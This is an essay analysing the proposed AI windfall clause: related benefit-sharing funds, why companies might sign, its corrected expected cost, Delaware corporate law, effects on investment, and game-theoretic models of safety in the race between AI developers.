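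A fund could give people income and influence if it held voting shares in AI companies and passed the votes on to the public. O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss such a scheme, in which nobody could sell their vote. They expected company directors to resist it with a "poison pill", a defence that makes a takeover prohibitively expensive once a buyer's stake reaches a threshold, often as low as 10% to 15%.

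### Recent work on sharing across borders

*Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* (2024) divides what countries might share into resources for developing AI, access to advanced AI systems, and financial benefits. A windfall clause provides only money, although a distributor could use it to buy the other two.

Governments may have their own reasons for taking part. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists economic development, technological independence, and geopolitical aims such as countering a rival's influence or rewarding countries that adopt common safety standards. A writer for Tech Policy Press warned that sharing led by the United States could concentrate power further and leave poorer countries with little leverage. A distributor that depended on one government for protection would face the same danger, and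 rules about its managers' nationality would not remove it.

The Windfall Trust is the most direct successor to the 2020 sketches and took its name from one of them. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* described plans for a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable first and eventually provide an income floor for all. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

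Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher there, set out the thinking behind it in *The Missing Institution*. She proposes a "global dividend" that would start in the poorest communities, and thinks the original windfall clause probably wouldn't raise enough to pay for it. She sees giving people a legal right to the money as one of the main difficulties. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, but they do not own the fund and the state can cut the payments. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians distributes casino income under tribal law that protects each member's entitlement. A right can also be too easy to give up. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply to brokers, and ownership ended up with a few very rich men.

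The Windfall Trust has since turned towards advising governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI and promises help with plans for individual countries. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the Trust a "policy accelerator". This work is useful, but it differs from holding a contract with an AI company and paying out the proceeds.

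More money is available for designing ways to share AI profits than in 2020. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, would commit an initial $250 million to research, pilots and help for workers. The programme covers windfall mechanisms and public wealth funds, including which institutions should run them and how to give people lasting claims on the gains. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a global fund for AI.

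## Why would a company sign, and may its directors agree to it?

Signing a windfall clause is voluntary, so a company's directors need both a reason to sign and the legal power to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a signatory would gain goodwill, recruit more easily and face less political risk. They also argued that directors may legally sign because the promise costs little when they make it. Both arguments depend on the clause's expected cost, and their estimate of that cost contains a mistake.

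### What the company might gain

Customers may prefer a company they consider generous. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies finding that companies with better records of social responsibility, such as charitable giving and environmental protection, tend to perform better financially. This correlation is weak evidence that generosity raises profits, because profitable companies have more to give away. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the political scientist David Vogel, who found a business case for only some companies, mainly those that build their brand on responsibility and those that activists have targeted.

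Leading AI developers may well belong among Vogel's exceptions. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, linked the pledge to the company's coming stock market listing and to increasingly negative public reactions to AI. But a promise earns goodwill only if people believe it. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's plan but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that he wouldn't get too excited before seeing evidence of what was happening. A windfall clause would give him even less evidence, since it might pay nothing for decades.

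One argument for signing is that it could make recruitment easier. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, one study found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. The study, Nyborg and Zhang's *Is corporate social responsibility associated with lower wages?* (2011), combined Norwegian wage records for about 109,000 full-time employees with surveys of students and young professionals. Respondents chose up to five employers they would most like to work for and ticked the qualities they associated with each. A company's reputation score was the share of the people choosing it who ticked social responsibility.

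The 38% figure compares a company that scored 1, meaning that everyone who chose it ticked the box, with a company that scored 0. No company scored above 0.88, and the average employee worked for one that scored about 0.35. The figure also isn't adjusted for industry, so it could partly reflect high pay in industries with poor reputations, such as oil. When Nyborg and Zhang adjusted for industry, the difference fell to 24%, and when they also adjusted for other qualities, such as innovation and gender equality, it fell to between 18% and 21%. Those lower figures apply to men. For women, the difference was between zero and about 6%.

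A more realistic improvement in reputation, of one standard deviation, would correspond to wages about 3% to 4% lower for men. That difference may not be an effect of reputation, and every company in the data was already a popular employer. When Nyborg and Zhang used only the pay that survey respondents reported themselves, a much smaller sample, they found no clear link.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a company and hired real workers. Advertising the company's social responsibility raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% pay rise would have. *Corporate social responsibility as a signal in the labor market* (2026) reports an experiment on whether workers accept lower pay because they expect a responsible employer to support them in hard times.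 The overall results did not fully support this theory, and the predicted effect appeared among men but not women.

Some people, then, will probably accept lower pay to work for a company they admire. O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and that staff at Google and Microsoft have protested against uses of their companies' technology. But none of these studies tested the effect of promising to give away part of a profit the company may never make.

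The political benefit is harder to measure. A company that earned more than 1% of world output would be an obvious target for heavy taxes or nationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people who expected money from the clause would press their governments to leave the company alone, and that other countries would object if its host country seized the company. They cite a large literature in which companies, especially in mining and oil, justify social spending as protection against political trouble, but this doesn't show whether governments respond to such spending.

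Signing might even increase the danger, because politicians could take a promise about enormous profits as a sign that the company expects to earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that signing is, if anything, evidence against a company's prospects, but they accept that the public may not see it that way.

### What the promise costs

To estimate the cost of signing, O’Keefe and colleagues return to the company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion, in 2010 dollars. They suppose that in 2019 it has a 1% chance of doing so, and that if it succeeds it will owe the same sum every year forever. A distant payment costs less in today's money because the company can invest in the meantime. They discount at 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies then had to offer investors for their capital. Their calculation is:

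0.01 × $488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = $649 million

Multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting is not quite the same as discounting at 10%. A dollar invested at 10% becomes $1.10 after a year, so the value today of a payment due next year is the payment divided by 1.1. That is the same as multiplying by about 0.909. Multiplying by 0.9 instead implies a discount rate of 11.1%. The difference is tiny over one year, but the first payment is 41 years away. Standard discounting gives:

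0.01 × $488.12 billion × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + 1/1.1⁴³ + …) = $1.08 billion

The true figure is therefore about two-thirds higher than the published one. Even this may be too low, because a company's cost of capital normally includes expected inflation, while the payments are stated in 2010 dollars, which exclude it. Allowing for 2% inflation reduces the discount rate to about 7.8% and raises the cost to about $3 billion.

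O'Keefe and colleagues compared their $649 million figure with the cash gifts of the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, which gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. They concluded that the clause would cost only 60% more. The corrected figure, $1.08 billion, is 2.6 times Gilead's giving. But the comparison overstates the clause's relative cost, because Gilead gave that money in a single year, while the $1.08 billion covers every payment the signatory might ever make. At a rate of 10%, $1.08 billion equals about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of Gilead's giving.

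The cost is low mainly because success is unlikely and far away, and both of those things can change.

| Chance of the windfall | Years until first payment | Expected cost today | Equivalent yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $1.08 billion | $108 million |
| 10% | 41 | $10.8 billion | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | 10 | $20.7 billion | $2.07 billion |
| 10% | 10 | $207 billion | $20.7 billion |

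For a company with a 10% chance of the windfall and payments starting in ten years, the same promise costs $207 billion, about 190 times the original amount. The higher chance multiplies the cost by ten, and the shorter wait multiplies it by another 19.

The evidence on goodwill and recruitment is weak, but signing early could be good business even if these benefits are small. A company that spends $10 billion a year on staff could recover $108 million by paying them about 1% less, which is possible if they value the clause at all. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, the benefits also begin on the day of signing, while the payments come much later. A company that signed late could not recover $20.7 billion a year even if all its staff worked for nothing. It would need an enormous benefit from elsewhere, and only protection from governments could plausibly be that large.

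### What Delaware law allows

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state's law lets a corporation give to charity, but its directors must use that power in the company's interests. Courts defer to directors who inform themselves, have no personal stake in a decision and rationally believe that it is good for the company. This is called the *business judgment rule*, and it exists partly because judges know that a sensible risk can look foolish in hindsight. The benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain, so goodwill is an acceptable reason for a gift.

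Delaware courts also require a gift to be "reasonable", and they use the tax-deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case that tested the size of a gift, *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990). Shareholders of Occidental Petroleum objected to the company paying for a museum to house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was worth 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The court held that the gift was reasonable without deciding which figure was right, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

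This is encouraging for a signatory, since a museum for the company head's paintings looks more self-serving than most corporate gifts. But the court was deciding only whether a settlement was fair, and did not try the shareholders' claims in full. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift, although shareholders have brought only a handful of challenges. Directors would probably lose the rule's protection if the charity employed them, but courts have not objected to directors who merely sit on a charity's board.

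In the $5 trillion example, the payment is 9.8% of profit, just under the 10% guide. A signatory whose profits reached 5% of GWP would owe 16% of them, which is well over the guide. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a court should judge the directors by the expected cost when they signed. They cite a 2007 Delaware case about the food company Tyson, which had promised that a consultant's wife would receive benefits after his death. The court explained that if shareholders challenged the promise as a waste of money, the relevant cost would be the risk Tyson took on when it made the promise, whatever it later paid.

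They also compare the clause with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares for six cents each. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. When he used the options in 2012 and 2013, he made more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but granting the options was reasonable because nobody knew how valuable the shares would become.

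The comparison with stock options shows that directors are allowed to make a promise that turns out to be extremely expensive, but it is less clear from the comparison what the company gets in return. Options encourage an executive to make the company more valuable. The distributor under a windfall clause has no such role, so directors have to rely on the less certain benefits of goodwill, recruitment and political protection.

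The 10% guide also suits young AI companies badly. A developer that is losing money has no taxable income, so the guide, applied literally, would allow no gift. A court would need another measure, such as the company's value. Under any measure, the legal argument would be weaker for a company close to a windfall. Directors could easily defend a promise with an expected cost of $1 billion at a company worth several hundred billion, but if the expected cost were $207 billion, they would have to explain what shareholders were getting in return.

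O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at Chinese law, though they stressed that none of them was an expert on it. The company law then in force required businesses to "bear social responsibilities". Courts could not enforce this requirement, but it suggests that Chinese law is at least as favorable to corporate giving. Several leading Chinese technology companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where the rules appear broadly similar to Delaware's.

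### What changes for public benefit corporations

The 2020 analysis concerned ordinary corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are now both Delaware *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public benefit, and the interests of everyone the company materially affects. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept the balance they strike unless no person of sound judgment would approve of it.

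A windfall clause is much easier to defend if the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors can count the good the money does as a reason in itself, whereas directors of an ordinary corporation have to explain how a gift will help the company. The case is stronger still if the company's stated purpose is for advanced AI to benefit humanity, as it is at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors could therefore agree to some clauses that cost shareholders more than they earn in goodwill. They still have to give real weight to shareholders' financial interests, so a promise to hand over nearly all future profit would be risky. A shareholder vote in favour would make a later challenge harder.

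The law allows these directors to sign but doesn't oblige them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the competing interests, so the people a windfall clause is meant to help cannot. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Developers that are ordinary corporations, such as Google's parent company Alphabet, still have to rely on the argument that signing has a low expected cost. Whether a signed clause would bind a company decades later depends mostly on contract law.

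### Would a likely winner sign?

A natural objection is that only companies that don't expect to pay will sign. The clause takes 9.8% of the windfall profits in every row of the table, but companies differ in how much of their value comes from those profits. For a company worth $1 trillion because of its existing business, with a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, the promise costs shareholders about 0.1% of their investment. It costs them nearly 10% when nearly all of a company's value comes from the hope of a windfall.

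O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a winner that refused to sign might not keep all its profits anyway. Mass unemployment and extreme inequality could lead governments to tax the company heavily or seize it, and a voluntary gift might satisfy the public at a lower price. In the example, signing would roughly pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing half the profits by 20 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from a contract that doesn't bind governments, which could let their citizens benefit from the payments and still raise taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues believe that signatories would gain overall, but they call this an empirical prediction and admit that they may have overlooked something.

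Bova and colleagues offer a different reason for a leader to sign. In their model, developers racing to build transformative AI risk a disaster that would leave all of them with nothing. A company minds losing the race less if the winner must give much of its prize to good causes, so a clause makes every company less tempted to neglect safety. No company owes anything unless all its competitors have joined, which protects it from being the only one to pay. But a single refusal would cancel the arrangement, and the model assumes nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A leader confident in the safety of its technology would have less reason to join.

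The opposite worry is that a promise cheap enough for companies to sign must be nearly worthless to everyone else, since a clause that only transfers money should have the same expected cost to the company as expected value to the recipients. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that shareholders and the public should value the future differently. Shareholders discount future money at 10% a year because they could invest elsewhere, but a permanent concentration of wealth and power would do about as much harm whether it began in 2030 or 2060.

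Even counting only the money, the value of the promise depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10%, a dollar due in 41 years is worth two cents today, but at 2% it is worth 44 cents. The promise that costs shareholders $1.08 billion would be worth about $110 billion to a public that discounted at 2%. Many recipients might also have lost their wages by the time the payments arrive, so each dollar could do more good than it does now. Some possible benefits, such as encouraging other companies to share their gains, do not require a windfall.

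A promise can therefore cost a company little and still be valuable, but some of the benefits claimed for it conflict. If a company gains by signing because governments then tax it less, those governments lose what it gains. The public as a whole would be better off only if the distributor used the money better than those governments would have, or sent it to people in countries that could not have taxed the company.

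### Has any developer signed?

No AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025. The question opened in May 2020, about three months after the report was published, and 121 people made forecasts. Their final combined estimate was 1%, and the question resolved as "No" on 1 February 2025.

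The pledges of 2026 have not changed this. Anthropic's plan is a gift of shares, and its founders' promise to give away most of their own stakes is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026). OpenAI's profit cap came closest, but it limited investors' returns, and the company adopted it before the 2020 report appeared.

This record counts against the claim that signing is good business. By the proposal's own reasoning, signing cost least at the beginning, and OpenAI almost certainly knew of the idea, given its close links to the report. But companies may never have had a finished contract to accept or reject. The 2020 proposal was only an illustration, so a willing company would first have had to draft the clause and find somebody to sign it with.

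## Would a clause deter investors or change the race between developers?

Even if directors are free to sign a windfall clause, investors can put their money elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of a company's present value. A promise to give some of them away should therefore barely affect what the company does now.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an unlikely outcome can still supply much of a company's value if it is large enough. Take a company with a 1% chance of becoming worth $50 trillion. That chance is worth $500 billion. If the rest of the business is worth another $500 billion, the hope of a windfall supplies half of the company's total value of $1 trillion. A clause that takes 10% of the windfall costs shareholders $50 billion, or 5% of the company. In general:

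fall in value = (share of value that comes from the windfall) × (share of the windfall owed)

This formula does not include the probability of the windfall, so a company that gets half of its value from a 0.1% chance of $500 trillion would also lose 5%.

O'Keefe and his co-authors are right only about companies whose share price reflects little expectation of a windfall. For a trillion-dollar company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, the clause costs shareholders about 0.1% of their investment if the first payment is 41 years away, but about 2% if it is ten years away.

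### Would signatories invest less?

A clause can have a small effect on a company's value and a larger one on its next project, because it takes a larger share of additional profit than of total profit. In *FHI Report*, a discussion of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former equity analyst writing as Larks described a project that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of 25% and a clause payment of 50%, 5% is left, which is probably less than the company pays for its capital.

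The 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of gross world product. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%. If investors demand a 10% return, a project without a clause must return 13.3% before tax. With a clause, it must return 18.2% in the 20% bracket and 40% in the 50% bracket. A signatory would drop projects whose pre-tax returns fall between 13.3% and the threshold for their bracket.

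These figures assume that the company gets no relief for its costs. In practice, companies generally deduct research spending from their profit in the year they incur it. A signatory in the 20% bracket that spent another $1 billion on research would owe $200 million less that year. The distributor would in effect bear a fifth of the cost and collect a fifth of the return, so the project would be about as attractive as it would be without the clause. A company that has not yet reached the windfall threshold gets almost no such relief, because it owes at most 1% of its profits. The clause therefore most discourages spending in the years before a windfall, when developers are still trying to build the technology that might earn one.

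O'Keefe and colleagues thought some loss of innovation might be acceptable, because AI research can harm people outside the company and the public has already helped pay for it by funding basic science and educating engineers. They also thought sharing a windfall mattered more than encouraging a company that already has one to earn more. Larks replied that a tax on profits is a poor way to prevent harm. Unlike a carbon tax, which falls on pollution, a clause would charge careful and careless developers the same amount if they earned the same profit.

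O'Keefe agreed that the clause would not target harm precisely, and compared it to a fuel tax that pays for road repairs. Fuel use is a rough measure of the damage a vehicle does to the road, and he expected AI profits to be a similarly rough measure of AI risks. He also accepted that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent, but said that its other benefits probably outweighed this drawback.

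Larks also cited the Chamley-Judd result in economics, which holds that taxing income from capital discourages investment and eventually makes everyone poorer. O'Keefe acknowledged that the report had not dealt with this argument. Whether a clause would discourage investment depends partly on where the windfall comes from. If it is a monopoly profit, well above what investors needed to fund the work, a company can give some of it away and still have been worth funding. But if it is the reward for a very risky investment, giving part of it away makes the next such investment harder to finance.

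### Would the money go to companies that had not signed?

The more worrying possibility is that public-spirited companies sign, investors prefer their rivals, and a less public-spirited company wins the race to build advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues called this a valid concern and added that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created perverse incentives.

A clause need not lower new investors' returns, because they can insist on a lower share price when they invest in a developer that has signed one. A company worth $1 trillion that wants to raise $100 billion must sell 9.1% of itself. If a clause reduces its value to $950 billion, it must sell 9.5%. The company can still raise the money, but its existing owners bear the cost. A young developer may have to raise money many times, and its owners give up noticeably more in each round if nearly all its value comes from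 the hope of a windfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed to protect new investors by paying the distributor in shares. The company could then issue preferred shares to new investors, giving them a claim on windfall profits that ranked ahead of the distributor's. Larks objected that neither step removes the burden.

Imagine that a company worth $1 trillion has a billion shares, each worth $1,000, and owes the distributor $100 billion. If it pays in cash, the company is worth $900 billion and each share is worth $900. If it instead issues 111 million new shares to the distributor, the company is still worth $1 trillion, but that value is divided among 1.111 billion shares, so each is again worth $900 and the distributor's holding is worth $100 billion. The company can also convert between the two by selling new shares to raise cash or using cash to buy shares back. The form of payment matters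 to investors only if it changes the amount, as it would if the contract promised a fixed percentage of the company instead of a fixed sum.

Ranking ahead of the distributor does not help investors much either. Seniority matters when a company cannot pay everybody, but a company earning more than 1% of GWP can. Investors in AI worry about how much of the profit they will have to share if the company is very successful, which is when a clause requires payment.

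Exempting all shares issued after the company signed is one version of the remedy that would work, but it would also let the company escape its commitment. If the company had 80 shares at signing and later sold another ten, the top rate would fall from 50% to 44.4% of its profits. As Larks pointed out, a start-up could keep selling exempt shares until the original ones made up about 1% of the company, and then buy those back.

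O'Keefe later favoured issuing shares to a trust when a developer signs the clause. These shares would rank behind all others and be worth very little at first. New investors would know exactly what claims already existed and could price them in, although they would still have to share a windfall.

Another commenter, Ramiro, suggested that developers' shareholders might want to insure one another. Any one company is more likely to lose the race than to win it, so a promise by the winner to compensate the losers could benefit them all. O'Keefe expected such an arrangement to conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A clause that pays charities instead of rivals avoids this arrangement but might still make losing less painful.

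### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

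A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". The team does not mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *L* to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *L*/*e*, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if *L* is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

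Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information can also increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the average risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, including its own. The risk is 19% if each team knows only its own capability, and 23% if both teams know both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

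### Adding a windfall clause

Bova and colleagues added two quantities to this model. The first is the share of the prize that the winner must donate, *t*. The second is how much the companies dislike the causes that receive the money, *d*. At *d* = 0, a company values a donated dollar as much as a dollar it keeps, and at *d* = 1 the donation is worth nothing to it. The expected payoffs become:

| Outcome | Without a clause | With a clause |
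|---|---|---|
| The company wins | *s* | *s* × (1 − *td*) |
| A rival wins | *s* × (1 − *e*) | *s* × [(1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*)] |

A loser gets some benefit from the winner's donations, so the companies behave as though their enmity had fallen to:

*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*)

In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the clause takes half the prize and *d* is 0.3, so that the companies value a donated dollar at 70 cents, their effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.68. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.58, even though it gives away half of what it wins. The follower's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.41.

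A company deciding before it knows anyone's capability will join if its average payoff is at least as high with the clause as without it. If the winner must donate the whole prize, no company has a reason to cut corners, so safety is complete and every company's payoff is 1 − *d*, the value it places on a donated dollar. With two companies, the average payoff without a clause is 0.58, so they will promise the entire prize if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more.

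Repeating the calculation for more dangerous races supports the finding that companies join more readily as the danger increases. The maximum capability is 2 in every row.

| Companies | Enmity | Risk of disaster without a clause | Lowest value of a donated dollar at which they join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 58 cents |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 29 cents |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 33 cents |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 7 cents |

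Further down the table, companies are willing to give up more to avoid the alternative because it is worse, not because the clause is more generous.

### What the results depend on

These results require companies to care about the causes that receive the money. If *d* is 1, the effective enmity equals the original enmity for any pledge short of the whole prize, so the clause has no effect on safety and only costs the winner money. This is because a company in this model loses nothing in a disaster except its chance of the prize. A clause that halves the value of the prize to everyone halves both the reward for winning and the loss from causing a disaster, so a company that cares only about its own profits would behave exactly as before.

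The effect also depends on the size of the pledge. In the two-company case with *d* at 0.3, donating half the prize reduces the average risk of disaster from 23% to 14%. Donating a tenth, roughly what the $5 trillion company would owe under the 2020 windfall function, reduces it only to 21%. Bova and colleagues mostly studied much larger pledges than O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed.

Bova and colleagues concluded that companies rarely wish to withdraw from a clause because the companies in their model could often still agree on one after learning one another's capabilities. But a leader that would accept some new clause may still prefer to withdraw from the one it has already signed. In the two-company case with a full pledge and *d* at 0.3, the winner receives 0.7 under the clause. A leader that is ahead by more than 0.35 would do better without it, and the model's assumptions imply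 a lead of that size in about 68% of races. Companies that are behind would want to keep the clause, but the likely winner usually would not.

The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues argue that companies gain so much from a safer race that they have a strong incentive to find ways to commit themselves. However, the winner has already received that benefit by the time its payment is due, and paying only makes it poorer. If its rivals foresee this, the clause will not lead them to race more cautiously. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether a court or someone else can make the winner pay.

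The model also makes some assumptions that are easier to relax. It assumes that every competitor must join before anyone owes anything, that there is only one winner, and that all companies feel the same way about the causes. Bova and colleagues suggest extending it to several winners and allowing companies to renegotiate.

### Would a smaller prize slow companies that care only about profit?

Later models give such companies something to lose besides the prize. In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players decide when to deploy an AI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability *q*, and a disaster costs each player *D*. The player that deploys second receives a share *S* of the prize. The payoffs are:

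first to deploy: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

second: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The harm from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Each player will deploy as soon as going first is better, however bad the disaster would be. This assumes that holding back does not reduce the risk, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system.

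Tan proposes a windfall clause as one solution and calculates the share that would make players wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together:

*S* = (1 − *q*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*)

If the AI is 90% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each player 100, the players should wait until the prize, *V*, reaches 33. Without sharing, they deploy at 11, when each expects to lose money overall. Giving a third of the prize to the player that comes second is enough to make them wait until 33.

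But the clause in the 2020 report pays the public, not the runner-up. If neither player values what the public receives, the clause makes winning less attractive without making losing any better. In Tan's equations, the necessary share then doubles, to two-thirds in this example.

A more detailed model of the companies gives a similarly large figure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Half of the industry's eventual value is a prize that an early finisher is more likely to win. The other half belongs to the companies whoever wins, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. In the main scenario, the companies devote 50% of their computing power to this research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is only a quarter of the industry's value,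 they devote 8% and the chance falls to 49%.

Gan does not discuss windfall clauses, but a clause covering all three companies could shrink the prize in this way. To reduce the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter, the clause would have to take two-thirds of it. If the prize is worth 3 and each company has another 1 of its own, for example, the prize must fall to 1, a quarter of the remaining 4. By Gan's equations, taking a tenth of the prize would leave the chance of catastrophe between 66% and 75%. These percentages come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. Gan's range of results also depends on the level of danger, and competition for the prize accounts for less of the risk when the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%.

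A single signatory would probably make little difference. When one company in the model cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three adopt the same restraint.

The shape of the windfall function may matter as well as the amount. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep developing until the percentage increase in profit from going further no longer justifies the added risk. A clause that took a flat 10% of all profits would not change that percentage, so the companies would stop at the same point. Rates that rise with profit would lower it. At a profit of $5 trillion in the 2020 example, earning 1% more increases what the signatory keeps by only about 0.89%. This gives the company a modest reason to stop sooner, whether or not it cares about the recipients.

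The results on trust are less encouraging for a voluntary clause. When companies have little confidence that their rival is rational enough to stop, both continue until disaster strikes. Racing forever can also become self-sustaining if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. A promise to share the prize would not fix either problem by itself.

Companies may also slow down without any contract. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can adjust their speed as they go. They race when shared risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and either pattern can persist in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, information makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because companies in that older model choose their level of safety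 only once, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up. A clause might be most useful at intermediate levels of risk, where a small change in incentives or expectations could help the companies settle on restraint.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They often chose the unsafe option even when the private risk was as high as 90%, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. This suggests that an agreement should benefit the companies that expect to lose the race. But the experiment did not test a windfall clause, and people playing a game have far less at stake than the directors of an AI company.

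### Could control of the donations make the race worse?

The discussion so far has assumed that the money would go to causes that all the companies view in the same way. Critics of the proposal worry that the winning company's chief executive would choose the causes. Ordinary profits belong to shareholders, including pension funds and millions of index-fund investors. A clause would take some of that money and could leave one person in charge of it.

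In the $5 trillion example, a founder who owned 10% of the company would have a claim on $500 billion of profit without a clause and $451 billion with one. But a founder who also directed the donations would control another $488 billion a year. The change would be proportionally far greater for a hired executive with 0.1% of the shares, who would give up about half a billion dollars of profit and, by directing the donations, gain control of the same $488 billion. The executive could not spend that money on personal luxuries, but many rich people care more about politics and favourite causes than about further luxuries.

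Rival executives might be more alarmed at losing to a political opponent with hundreds of billions of dollars to give away than at losing to a company with a broad group of shareholders. Any shares they owned in the winner would also be less of a consolation.

A small change to the model of Bova and colleagues shows when the worry is justified. In this version, the winner values its own donations as highly as profit, and *d* measures only how much the losers dislike them. Effective enmity is then (1 − *t*)*e* + *td*. The clause makes the race more dangerous whenever *d* is greater than *e*, meaning that the losers would rather the winner kept the money than gave it to the winner's causes. If enmity is 0.5, the pledge is half the prize and *d* is 0.9, effective enmity rises to 0.7. The leader with a lead of 0.2 then reduces its safety from 0.4 to 0.29, whereas the clause raised it to 0.68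 when the money went to causes that all the developers valued.

All three of the sketches by O'Keefe and his co-authors give the money to a separate distributor rather than the chief executive. But a company would have to agree to the distributor's design, and its management could heavily influence that choice. The company's board would probably prevent outright theft, but boards are often weak where a founder holds most of the votes, and they have no special competence in choosing which causes to fund.

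Shareholders could instead direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. That would take the power away from the chief executive, but shareholders who already gave to charity could reduce their other gifts by the same amount, so the clause would change almost nothing for them.

The better solution is for all signatories to name the same distributor and fix its purposes before anyone knows which company will win. Executives at the losing companies would then see the money go to causes they had already accepted, and no company could gain control of it by finishing first. The companies would have to agree on those causes, which might be difficult if their executives disagree about politics. They could more easily agree on a narrow purpose, such as reducing extreme poverty, than on a general mandate to benefit humanity.

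## Could a company avoid paying?

A signatory could try to keep its windfall without breaking the contract by arranging its business so that it owes very little. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that, with trillions of dollars at stake, a company would have strong reasons to look for loopholes. They propose safeguards against moving profits to affiliates, paying dividends first and selling the AI. They say much less about a company that spends its profits on growth before it has to report them.

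### Moving profits to an affiliate

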